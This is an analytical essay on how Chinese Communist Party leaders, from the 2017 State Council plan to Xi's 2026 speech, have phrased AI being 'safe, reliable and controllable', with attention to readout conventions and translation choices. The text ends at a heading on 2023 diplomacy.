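# How Chinese leaders have spoken about AI safety since the 2018 Politburo session

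## How Chinese leadership statements are made and how to read them

Since 2018 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have repeatedly said that artificial intelligence (AI) must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, used the phrase in October 2018 before the Politburo, the body of about 25 senior leaders that he heads. He repeated it to the Politburo in April 2025 and to an international audience in Shanghai in July 2026. The discussion of risk around the phrase grew from one sentence in 2018 to a full paragraph in 2025, and by 2026 Xi was speaking of AI slipping out of human control.

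The Party has authority over the Chinese state. Its leaders set the direction of policy, and ministries, regulators and provinces turn it into rules and budgets. Because the leaders deliberate in private, Chinese officials and foreign analysts both rely heavily on a small set of published texts. These texts vary considerably in their authority and in how much they reveal.

### Who speaks, and through which texts

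The most authoritative texts are those that the leadership approves as a group: reports to the Party Congress, five-year plans, and the communiqués and decisions of the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo comes. The RAND researcher Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, traces this authority to the slow consensus-building behind each text. Drafters of a Party Congress report can receive several thousand proposed revisions over a year. The Decision of the July 2024 Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, is also one of these leadership-approved texts. It is public in full, but a document like this covers all of national policy and may give AI safety a single clause. The Party also publishes official books that explain a decision to the officials who must study it. These books rank below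 the decision but are often the best guide to what a clause is supposed to mean.

The Politburo normally meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and current business, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a short summary, or readout, which need not list everything discussed. The meeting of 30 January 2026, a week after the Party announced the purge of a Politburo member, also dealt with "other matters". The Center for China Analysis' *China 5* points out that this phrase sometimes conceals politically sensitive business.

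Politburo study sessions (集体学习) are separate from Politburo meetings. At a study session, an expert lectures on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held both a meeting on the economy and a study session on AI. A study-session readout carries Xi's considerable personal authority, but the session produces no formal decision.

Xi also speaks in public, and his office releases those speeches in full, sometimes with an official English version. His internal speeches are published late, if at all, usually in the Party journal *Qiushi*. In early 2026, *Qiushi* published remarks on building a "powerful currency" that Xi had made internally in 2024. A speech he gave to a study session in November 2015 came out only in August 2020. Lance Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, connects that release to Xi's effort to bring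 the Party back to Marxism. A speech published late is therefore evidence both of what Xi said at the time and of when the leadership wanted a wider audience to hear it.

The table runs roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Text | Source of its authority | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Committee decision | Collective approval by the leadership | Full text, often with only a clause on AI |
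| Politburo meeting readout | Agreement among Politburo members | Short summary that can omit items |
| Study-session readout | Xi's instructions to colleagues and officials | Summary of Xi's speech, almost nothing of the lecture or discussion |
| Internal speech in *Qiushi* | Xi's own words | A much fuller text, months or years late |
| Open speech | Xi's own words, partly for foreign listeners | Full text at once |
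| Official explanatory book | The decision it explains | The most detail on individual clauses |

### Inside a study session

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002 with one on the constitution. Under Xi they have taken place about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting.

Politburo study sessions take months to prepare. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the topics, presumably with the general secretary's final approval. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, by the political scientist Yiyi Lu (2007), describes the next steps in Hu's time. A ministry assembled a research team and chose the lecturers, the team had about three months to write, and central Party offices checked the text. Officials then attended two or three full rehearsals and commented on the lecturers' volume, tone and pace.

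Press accounts from Hu's years describe sessions of about two hours, with 80 minutes of lectures, 30 minutes of discussion and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. Practice has loosened since. Xi cut the usual number of lecturers from two to one, brought in more officials and business executives, held some sessions without any lecturer and took the Politburo on field trips. Both AI sessions kept to the classic form, with an academic as lecturer. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke in 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in 2025.

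Xinhua then publishes its summary, which Gore calls "sanitised". The 2025 summary, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), leaves out most of the event. It gives one sentence to Zheng's lecture, without describing its content, and one to the members' discussion, reporting only that they listened and talked. The rest covers Xi's remarks. Such a summary may leave out real argument. A lecturer interviewed by China Daily (2007) recalled that leaders sometimes disagreed and that the debates could be quite vigorous, and Lu mentions a 2004 session that ran past three hours because members kept talking.

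Why go to this trouble, when a leader who wants expert advice can simply call in an expert? Lu's answer is that learning is only one of several purposes:

- A session signals to lower officials what the leadership cares about, and news coverage spreads the signal.
- Studying a question together makes it easier for the leaders to agree on a course of action.
- Preparation draws in ministries and researchers, which helps with implementation later. Staff of the Party's General Office told reporters that this mattered more than improving decisions.
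- The practice gives the leaders an image as people who study and consult.

Lu adds commemoration, publicity for new programmes and talent-spotting, and warns that sessions are more about symbolism than policy-making. Gore thinks they have moved even further towards signalling under Xi. There are exceptions. A lecturer who spoke on education in 2006 believed his talk had helped bring about subsidies for poor rural students. Still, the readout of a session on AI is much better evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear than of what the Politburo learned or thought there.

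### Why analysts compare set phrases

The Party communicates through fixed formulations, or *tifa* (提法), and its ideologues treat the exact wording as part of the policy. A 1978 *People's Daily* article, quoted by Wang, said that a "minute difference" in a *tifa* is a massive difference in theory. Officials are expected to show support for a new phrase by repeating it word for word, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). Analysts therefore compare successive texts to see which words are new, which have been dropped, and which have moved to a more authoritative kind of document.

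Wang's main example is the pairing of development and security. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that gave security equal weight with development, whereas the older line put development first. The Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the five-year plan that followed still put development first. The Central Committee did not adopt a settled version, "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), until 2020. Wang found 655 references to it in Chinese newspapers that year, up from 40 the year before. He infers that other leaders had quietly resisted. An analyst in 2014 could not have known this, because the lack of response to Xi's phrases became apparent only after the Central Committee adopted one.

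Word counts are a poor guide to the leadership's priorities. Wang thinks a phrase's position and who takes it up matter, not how often it appears. Many commentators concluded that security had gained on other priorities because the word for it appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, which Wang considers a mistake. A newspaper of the Central Party School had already criticised this kind of counting in 2012.

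Even careful comparison has limits. The readouts are edited summaries, so a phrase missing from one may have been in the speech. English readers can face a second cut, because Chinese official media often publish much less in English, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) remarked of the first AI session. (DigiChina is a translation and analysis project.)

Repetition may be no more than routine. Days after the April 2025 session, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to take up Xi's instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that Zhejiang's Party secretary pledged more work on computing power and wider use of AI. Such a pledge shows loyalty, and perhaps which parts of the message a province finds attractive, but it is weak evidence of conviction. Likewise, when Xi repeats a phrase after seven years, he may be reaffirming a considered position, or his drafters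 may have reused wording from the previous text.

A topic's absence from a readout proves even less. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence. She called the text "one brief glimpse" into the Party's thinking and did not conclude that the leaders were unaware of either, since Chinese bodies were writing standards for generative AI at the time. Wang, who says he has misread a phrase himself, thinks the method can show what the Party has done, and sometimes why, but rarely what it will do next.

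### One Chinese phrase, three English versions

Leadership statements can be compared word by word only in the original Chinese. The English translation of the formula on AI, for example, has changed twice while the Chinese has stayed the same.

| Date | Chinese | English | Translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | DigiChina |
| April 2025 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | CSET |
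| July 2026 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | Official English text |

China's leaders did not shift their concern from security in 2018 to safety in 2025, or give up on reliability in 2026, though the right-hand columns alone might suggest they did. CSET's translation uses nouns for grammatical reasons. In the official bilingual text of Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the Chinese still includes the word for "reliable" (可靠). The translators either used two English words for the first term and left out "reliable", or translated "reliable" as "secure".

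The first difficulty in reading these statements is the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), so translators into English must choose between them. In February 2025 Xi told a study session on public order to strengthen work on several fronts, which the Takshashila Institution translates as production safety, food and drug safety, and "network and AI security". The Chinese uses *anquan* throughout, and the translator switched from "safety" to "security" partway through the list. The English version of the July 2026 speech translates the same word as "security" in some places and "safety and security" in others. In one of those places, the Chinese gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), but the English states only that China "lays great emphasis" on safety and security.

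Context can help decide between "safe" and "secure". In 2018 the formula came straight after a mention of national security, which makes "secure" a reasonable choice. In 2025 it closed a passage on laws, ethics and monitoring, where "safe" reads more naturally. DigiChina's editor, looking back at the 2018 choice, wrote that a translation of the term is "rarely perfect, and varies by context". Arguments about whether Beijing means protection from accidents or from enemies should not rely much on either English word.

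### What "controllable" can mean

"Controllable" is a fair translation of *kekong* (可控), but both words leave open who is supposed to control what.

In AI safety, the obvious reading of "controllable" is that humans control the machine. Xi's July 2026 speech supports this reading, because under a heading on making AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控) he asks that AI always remain under human control. Earlier texts do not state this meaning explicitly, so applying it to 2018 is a guess.

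A second possibility is that the word means political control, with the Party and its regulators keeping a technology, and what people do with it, within bounds they have set. No leadership text defines the word this way, but this meaning fits the rules China had written by 2025. Those rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI noted in the DigiChina forum.

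The best-documented sense comes from the computer industry, where the question is whether a buyer can trust a supplier. "Secure and controllable" appeared in Chinese rules for bank technology that Beijing suspended after American protests, then again in draft insurance rules of October 2015, as The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) recounts. The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), a national standard published six weeks before Xi's first AI session, gives a fuller definition. Users must keep control of their own data and of the product, which the supplier must not operate over a network without permission. They must also stay free to choose, so that the supplier cannot exploit their dependence by forcing updates or cutting off supply. This definition does not require the supplier to be Chinese, but CSIS's *How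 Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warned that regulators might see local firms as more controllable simply because no foreign government could pressure them.

The phrase 安全可控 concerns a customer and a vendor in the 2018 standard, but humans and their machines in the 2026 speech.

The supplier problem also has its own phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which is easy to confuse with the AI formula. *Zizhu* means acting on one's own. DigiChina usually translates it as "independent" or "indigenous" and explains that this means independence from troublesome foreign dependencies or interference. In 2020 Xi called for supply chains that were *zizhu kekong*, which TechCentral's *China's Xi wants to diversify supply chains amid US curbs* (2020) translated as "independent and controllable". CSET's "autonomously controllable" is literal but could mislead in a text about AI,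 where "autonomous" suggests a machine acting by itself.

Both phrases occur in the April 2025 readout. Xi first calls for a *zizhu kekong* system of AI hardware and software, in a sentence about mastering advanced chips; the formula follows three paragraphs later, in the passage on risk. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, read the first phrase as a direct response to American technology controls. *Zizhu kekong* refers to control over the chips, software and supply chains that AI depends on, while the formula refers to control over AI itself. Neither kind of control guarantees the other. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips, for example, could still escape its operators' control.

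## October 2018: one sentence on risk in a speech about growth

Fifteen months before Xi brought the formula to the Politburo, China's cabinet, the State Council, had used it in a published plan to make the country a world leader in AI.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划, 2017) came out on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and lead overall by 2030, with a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), published twelve days later, introduced it to English readers as a "seminal document".

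The plan opens by surveying the situation under five headings. The first four cover technical progress, international competition, the economy and social services, and the fifth covers uncertainty. Under the fifth, the State Council wrote that AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It wanted officials to act early and keep risk as low as possible, and it ended the paragraph with the formula.

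| Text | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 plan | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展 | ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI |
| October 2018 readout | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |

The 2018 text lacks the final word, 发展 ("development"). In 2017 the three adjectives described how AI should develop, and in 2018 they described AI itself. Read strictly, the 2018 wording sets a higher standard, since a well-managed industry can still make an unreliable product. But Xi's drafters may just have been shortening the phrase.

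The 2018 session therefore adopted an existing phrase, but it is less clear whether the State Council's drafters invented it. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控) was in Chinese rules on buying computer technology by 2015. The plan also uses this shorter pair twice, once about AI applications and once about keeping AI's development within bounds, so the drafters may have added only "reliable".

A later part of the plan calls for a "system for AI safety oversight and assessment" (人工智能安全监管和评估体系) and describes what it should contain:

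- research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, and a mechanism for monitoring and early warning
- two layers of regulation, one to hold designers accountable and the other to supervise how people use the technology
- tougher penalties for misusing data, invading privacy and breaching ethics
- test methods, a shared testing platform and safety certification, with attention to a system's riskiness, uncertainty and explainability

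The State Council wanted the first ethical norms and rules in some fields by 2020, and an initial body of law and a capacity to assess and control AI safety by 2025. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan's closest reference to machines escaping human control is "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which it lists among problems for international research. The term suggests robots that come to work against human purposes, though the plan does not define it.

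### The session of 31 October 2018

The session's stated subject was the current state and trends of AI development. According to DigiChina, the lecturer, Gao Wen, sat on an expert committee formed earlier that year to help carry out the 2017 plan. His lecture is not public, and the readout does not describe its content. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao's February 2025 article in the *People's Daily*, explains Xi's statements on AI, but it was written more than six years after the lecture and is no guide to what he told the Politburo.

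The leaders' more immediate worry that day was the economy. They had just met to discuss it and expected the trade war with the United States to make it worse, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*. Washington was accusing China of stealing technology, and both Washington and Brussels objected to state programmes such as "Made in China 2025", in which AI had an important place. Nine days earlier, on a visit to the appliance maker Gree, Xi had called for key technologies to be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or independent of foreign suppliers. His remarks appear in *Excerpts from Xi Jinping's Important Statements on Scientific and Technological Innovation* (习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编, 2023), a collection for Party study.

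The readout reflects these concerns. The shares below are approximate and refer to Chinese characters, of which the readout has roughly 1,650.

| Order | Subject | Share of the readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Why AI matters for growth and global competition | 20% |
| 2 | Basic research, core technology, applications and talent | 25% |
| 3 | AI in industry and infrastructure | 23% |
| 4 | Livelihoods and social governance | 15% |
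| 5 | Potential risks, ending in the formula | 2.5% |
| 6 | Law, ethics and social questions | 3% |
| 7 | Instructions to officials | 3% |

The rest covers the date, the lecturer and the discussion.

Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along. He described it as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research and wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The readout doesn't contain the phrase *zizhu kekong*, but the idea appears in a different paragraph, well before the formula. Xi then said that the economy, which was moving from rapid growth to what the Party calls high-quality growth, needed AI as a new source of productivity.

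In the last paragraph, Xi first asked for more AI in education, health care, housing, transport and care for elderly and disabled people. He also wanted government to use it in services, decision-making, smart cities and public security. He turned to risk only after these requests.

Much of this language came from the 2017 plan. The speech describes AI with the same five features in the same order, from deep learning to autonomous operation, and attributes its progress to the same list of technologies. It also copies the plan's description of an "intelligent economy" almost word for word. Xi's drafters probably worked from the plan, which would explain how the formula reached the Politburo.

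### The safety passage

The first three rows below make up the passage's sentence on risk, and the rest make up its sentence on law and ethics. The English translation is DigiChina's, except for the closing words of the last row.

| Chinese | English |
| --- | --- |
| 要加强人工智能发展的潜在风险研判和防范 | "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI" |
| 维护人民利益和国家安全 | "safeguard the interests of the people and national security" |
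| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| 要整合多学科力量 | "integrate multi-disciplinary capabilities" |
| 加强人工智能相关法律、伦理、社会问题研究 | "strengthen research on legal, ethical, and social issues related to AI" |
| 建立健全保障人工智能健康发展的法律法规、制度体系、伦理道德 | "establish and improve laws and regulations, systems and institutions, and ethics and moral principles" for AI's healthy development |

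The sentence on risk has 42 characters. Together with the sentence on law and ethics, it takes up 95 characters, a little under 6 per cent of the readout. The passage comes just before the routine closing instructions to officials, and neither the headline nor the opening summary mentions risk.

The word "healthy" connects the passage to the headline, which calls for the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. In the last row of the table, laws and ethics are the means of keeping development healthy. A reader who knew this usage could take the headline as a mild hint that growth needed rules, though "healthy" is not explained this way elsewhere in the readout.

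The passage describes the risks only as "potential", so a reader cannot tell whether Xi had in mind unemployment, faulty products, foreign attack or uncontrollable machines. Both sentences begin with 要 ("must" or "it is necessary to") and have no subject, a common construction in Party documents that leaves officials to work out who should act. The passage also includes no deadline and no mechanism for finding or reporting dangers. The 2017 plan contained far more guidance for ministries on AI safety.

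### How observers read the session

Coverage at the time was mostly about growth and rivalry. Cao's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the session without mentioning risk, law or ethics. The report by the state broadcaster CGTN, *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018), was similar.

The South China Morning Post put "control" in its headline, but the article was about China having a firm grasp of core technologies. The newspaper saw the session as a sign that Beijing would keep pursuing technological dominance despite American complaints. This was a fair reading, given the session's agenda and how little of the readout dealt with risk.

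DigiChina paid more attention to rules. Its introduction described AI as important to China's "development and governance goals", and its editors highlighted three passages, including the sentence on law and ethics but not the formula. The formula came from a government plan, and Xi used it near the end of a long speech, so observers in 2018 had little reason to expect him to still be using it eight years later.

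### What the legislature heard

Other senior officials heard much more about risk. In autumn 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws. The text of his lecture is public, unlike that of Gao's. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called AI a "double-edged sword" and divided opinion about it into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". He told the legislators that the devil camp considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also described a February 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions on how people might use AI maliciously.

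The possible harms Tan listed included "loss of control over security", legal and ethical disorder, and loss of privacy. He also raised questions that a legislature might have to settle: whether an AI system can be a legal person, who owns what it creates, how to deal with discrimination, and what traffic rules driverless cars need.

The mention of lost control should not be taken as a warning about machines seizing power, because Tan listed the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years among popular misconceptions. He said general AI, meaning a system that can handle many kinds of task as a human brain does, was "still in its starting phase". The danger he stressed for China was a bubble, because local governments, companies and investors had rushed into AI after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He also thought China lacked in-depth analysis of AI's social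 effects and needed to write its laws faster.

Tan also used a version of the formula. He looked forward to a mechanism that would safeguard AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development". He reversed Xi's order of the last two adjectives and included "development", as the 2017 plan had. Officials evidently did not yet have to repeat the formula exactly.

### A fuller text of Xi's speech

Some of what Xi said about risk later appeared in the collection that records his visit to Gree. The office running a Party study campaign in one city's science and technology system compiled it in April 2023. Seven of its extracts are dated to the 2018 study session. Five closely match the readout. The other two are about risk, and only the formula and the sentence on law and ethics from them appear in the readout.

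In the first of these, Xi calls AI a double-edged sword, as Tan did. He warns that it may change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy, and challenge international norms. He then cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that the rise of powerful AI could be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Xi says China must prepare before trouble comes and ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

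In the second extract, Xi first says that Chinese research on AI safety is "relatively weak" (相对薄弱) and that policy and law are lagging. He then asks officials to speed up work on a safety oversight and assessment system, to study AI's effects on national security and secrecy, and to build a mechanism for monitoring and early warning. The sentence on law and ethics follows.

| | 2017 plan | 2018 readout | Fuller 2018 text |
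| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named risks | Jobs, law and ethics, privacy, international norms | None | The same four |
| China's readiness | Rules and standards in urgent need of improvement | Not discussed | Safety research weak, policy and law behind |
| Safety oversight and assessment system | Yes, in detail | No | Yes, in outline |
| Monitoring and early warning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Danger from powerful AI | "Robot alienation", undefined | No | Hawking's remark |
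| Responsible body | A leading group on science and technology reform, to promote AI laws | None | None |

Most of the additional material comes from the 2017 plan, some of it word for word, though the Hawking reference and the blunt judgement on Chinese safety research do not. Xi was therefore giving his authority to measures the State Council had already announced, and pressing officials to move faster. The April 2025 readout was the first published summary of a study session on AI to mention monitoring and early warning, but both had been government policy since 2017, and Xi had apparently asked for them in 2018.

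The fuller text also weakens the case for translating the formula's first word as "secure." In the extract, the formula follows Hawking's remark about humanity's future, not a mention of national security, so "safe" fits better and "controllable" could well include human control of machines. The extract makes that reading more plausible but not certain, because Xi does not state it and the same paragraph also mentions jobs and privacy.

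How much of the whole speech dealt with risk is unknown. The two extracts run to about 330 characters, three and a half times the length of the published passage, but Xinhua may have shortened the rest of the speech just as heavily. The collection doesn't show whether it did. Its compilers included even the readout's opening summary as an extract, which suggests that they took the growth material from Xinhua and only the risk material from a fuller source.

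Secrecy is not a convincing explanation for the cuts either. On 17 September, six weeks before the session, Xi had written to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government. In January 2019 he told provincial and ministerial leaders to speed up AI legislation and early-warning systems for science and technology. The passage is most likely short because Xinhua was summarising a speech whose main message, in the middle of a trade war, was to develop AI faster.

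## 2019 to 2023: ministries work out the idea, and leaders return to it after ChatGPT

In 2018 Xi asked officials to guard against AI's risks without publicly explaining what would make AI "controllable". Over the next three years an expert committee linked to the science ministry worked out much of the detail, while the leadership said little. The leaders returned to the subject in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between April and November they treated AI first as an economic matter, then as a security matter and finally as a diplomatic one.

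| Date | Text | Who spoke | To whom | AI treated as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2019 | Governance principles | Expert committee | Everyone involved in developing AI | Ethics and engineering |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | The same committee | Officials, developers, suppliers, users | Ethics and engineering |
| April 2023 | Meeting readout | Politburo | Officials who run the economy | Economic |
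| May 2023 | Meeting readout | National Security Commission | Security officials | Security |
| August 2023 | Speech in Johannesburg | Xi | Leaders of Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa | Security and diplomatic |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Other governments | Diplomatic |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Governments and AI companies | Diplomatic |

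### The 2019 principles

On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee published eight principles for "responsible" AI. The office responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee. According to the notice published with the principles, the office's reasons included AI's "healthy development" and more research on legal, ethical and social issues. Both expressions are in the readout of Xi's 2018 speech, so the committee looks like a direct response to it.

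The formula appears in the opening paragraph as one of the document's aims. DigiChina had translated its first word as "secure" in 2018 and now used "safe/secure", while the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (2019) chose "safety" for its English version. The Chinese wording was not yet fixed either. The principles follow Xi's order (安全可靠可控), but the notice above them swaps the last two adjectives (安全可控可靠). *New principles in place for future AI growth*, published in China Daily (Zhang, 2019), gives the phrase as "safe, controllable and responsible use".

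Under the fifth principle, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), AI systems should steadily become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable (可控性), until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The committee also wanted systems to resist interference better, and a national ability to assess and manage AI safety. Engineers can improve this kind of controllability by degrees. It is unrelated to trust in a supplier, the subject of the 2018 standard on computer products.

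In the eighth principle, the committee called for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI in the future" (未来更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a way that benefits humanity (有利于人类). DigiChina's translation renders "humanity" as "society", which makes the sentence sound more ordinary than it is. More than three years before ChatGPT, the committee connected the "potential risks" of the 2018 readout to systems that did not yet exist.

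The principles contain no penalties or deadlines, and nearly every sentence is about what people "should" do.

### The 2021 ethical norms

The same committee issued a longer document, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, on 25 September 2021. Its 25 articles include six general requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. "Management" here means planning, making policy, setting standards and supervising, so a good part of the document applies to officials. Article 7 forbids them to abuse their powers over AI in ways that harm people's lawful rights.

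These are the provisions closest to what Xi would later say, from the Chinese text on the science ministry's website.

| Article | For whom | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Everyone | 有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行 | the right to halt an AI system at any time |
| 3 | Everyone | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| 8 | Managers | 风险监测和评估 | risk monitoring and assessment |
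| 8 | Managers | 建立有效的风险预警机制 | set up an effective early-warning mechanism for risks |
| 12 | Developers | 提升……可靠性、可控性 | improve reliability and controllability |
| 17 | Suppliers | 研究制定应急机制 | work out emergency mechanisms |
| 17 | Suppliers | 协助相关主体依法依规对人工智能系统进行干预 | help the relevant parties intervene in AI systems, in line with laws and rules |

In Article 3, "controllable" means that people control the machine, a point the leadership's texts had left open. Under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), the committee wrote that humans must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI and halt a system. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates the last of these as the right to "terminate" a system's operation, but the Chinese verb, 中止, normally means to suspend or break off, so "halt" is closer.

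Refusing a service and leaving an interaction are consumer rights, and Article 16 requires suppliers to give users a simple way to turn AI features off. Someone who switches off a shopping app's recommendations is exercising human control in this sense. But the committee wrote "humans" (人类) in Article 3 and "users" (用户) in Article 16, and it didn't limit the clause on human control to consumer products. The wording therefore also covers a runaway system, whether or not the committee had one in mind.

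Article 8 begins with Xi's instruction to strengthen the analysis of "potential risks in the development of AI", repeated character for character from the 2018 readout. The committee then added monitoring, assessment and early warning, which the State Council had already requested in 2017. Article 17 goes further than either text on what to do after something goes wrong. Suppliers should monitor their systems, respond to users' reports, prevent systemic failures and plan how to compensate people who suffer losses. They should also be ready to help "the relevant parties" intervene. The committee did not identify these parties, who could be customers, regulators or the police.

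In April 2025, Xi called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum on that speech, Wagner and Zhou pointed to the 2021 norms as a precedent. The norms are a fairly loose precedent, because they divided these tasks among different people, with managers responsible for early warning and suppliers for emergencies, and because Article 8 ends by describing the object of all this work as AI's "ethical risks" (伦理风险).

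Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China was choosing a "heavy-handed model" and that the state was thinking hard about long-term changes, "from social alienation to existential risks". The second point has some support in the committee's two texts, although neither uses the term "existential risk" and the norms warn against both exaggerating and underestimating ethical risks. "Heavy-handed" is harder to defend because, as CSET noted, the norms contain no penalties and no means of enforcement. Part of their vocabulary later entered official procedure. In April 2026, four and a half years after the norms, ten government departments issued a trial guideline that told ethics reviewers to look at "controllability and trustworthiness", the heading from Article 3 of the norms, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics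 governance* (2026).

### April 2023: general-purpose AI as an economic priority

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy, which was recovering from the pandemic. Its readout has one sentence on AI:

| Chinese | English |
| --- | --- |
| 要重视通用人工智能发展 | attach importance to the development of general-purpose AI |
| 营造创新生态 | create an ecosystem for innovation |
| 重视防范风险 | attach importance to guarding against risks |

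According to Heide's post for the research organisation GovAI, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first readout of a Politburo meeting to promote general-purpose AI. The leadership's earlier plans had rarely mentioned such systems. Because the sentence came from a Politburo meeting, it also had the members' agreement.

The sentence is in a passage on industrial policy, directly after a sentence on China's lead in new-energy vehicles. In a later passage on economic risks, the Politburo discussed property developers and local government debt but not AI. The leaders wanted China to build the technology and attached a short condition about risk.

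Xinhua's English report, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), is more dramatic. It translates 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and leaves out the word "development", so the Politburo seems to be calling for attention to AGI itself. The Chinese term can mean AGI, but it can also mean AI that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does. Heide quotes a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", but this doesn't settle which meaning was intended.

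In *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, the South China Morning Post interpreted the term as AGI and reported that the leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about its dangers. The last clause of the leaders' sentence partly supports this reading, but it is six Chinese characters long and describes no danger.

Beijing's city government acted on the sentence within weeks. It issued two plans for general-purpose AI, and Heide's description of them is mostly about supply. The city would pool computing power from the cloud company Aliyun and a local supercomputing centre, bring in more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, gather training data and pay for research on algorithms. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent", and Heide attributes the shortage partly to American export controls. The plans also included a section on safety, which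 bears on why the leadership's tone changed.

### May 2023: AI on the national security list

A month after the Politburo meeting, AI came up in a very different setting. On 30 May Xi chaired the National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security work, at its first meeting since the 2022 Party Congress. He warned security officials to prepare for worst-case scenarios and even "dangerous storms", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). The readout then lists five tasks:

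1. protect political security, which in Party usage means above all the security of the Party's rule
2. raise the level of security governance for network data and AI (提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平)
3. speed up a system for monitoring national security risks and giving early warning of them
4. strengthen the law on national security
5. strengthen public education about it

The formula does not appear, nor does anything about reliability or control. *Anquan* here almost certainly means security, given the body that was meeting and the first item on its list. Heide nevertheless quotes Xi as calling for "a raised level of AI safety governance". His version also leaves out network data, and an English reader could take it for a statement about accidents or dangerous models. Xinhua's "security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" makes it clearer that AI was listed alongside other security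 concerns. The Chinese has no punctuation between the nouns, so "networks, data and AI" would also be a fair translation.

The third task, for which the commission approved guidelines, resembles the early-warning mechanism in the 2021 norms. But it covers every kind of threat to national security, and nothing in the readout connects it to AI in particular.

The security label was a recent addition. On 29 May, the day before the commission met, the *People's Daily* introduced a new collection of Xi's writings on science and summarised his 2018 speech on AI. The summary covers global competition, core technology, industry and daily life, but not risk, law or ethics. On 1 June, the Party propaganda department of the Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学党委宣传部, 2023) sent a study booklet round the university in which this summary appears some 25 pages after the commission's readout, which includes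 AI on the security list.

### August to November 2023: the formula in diplomacy

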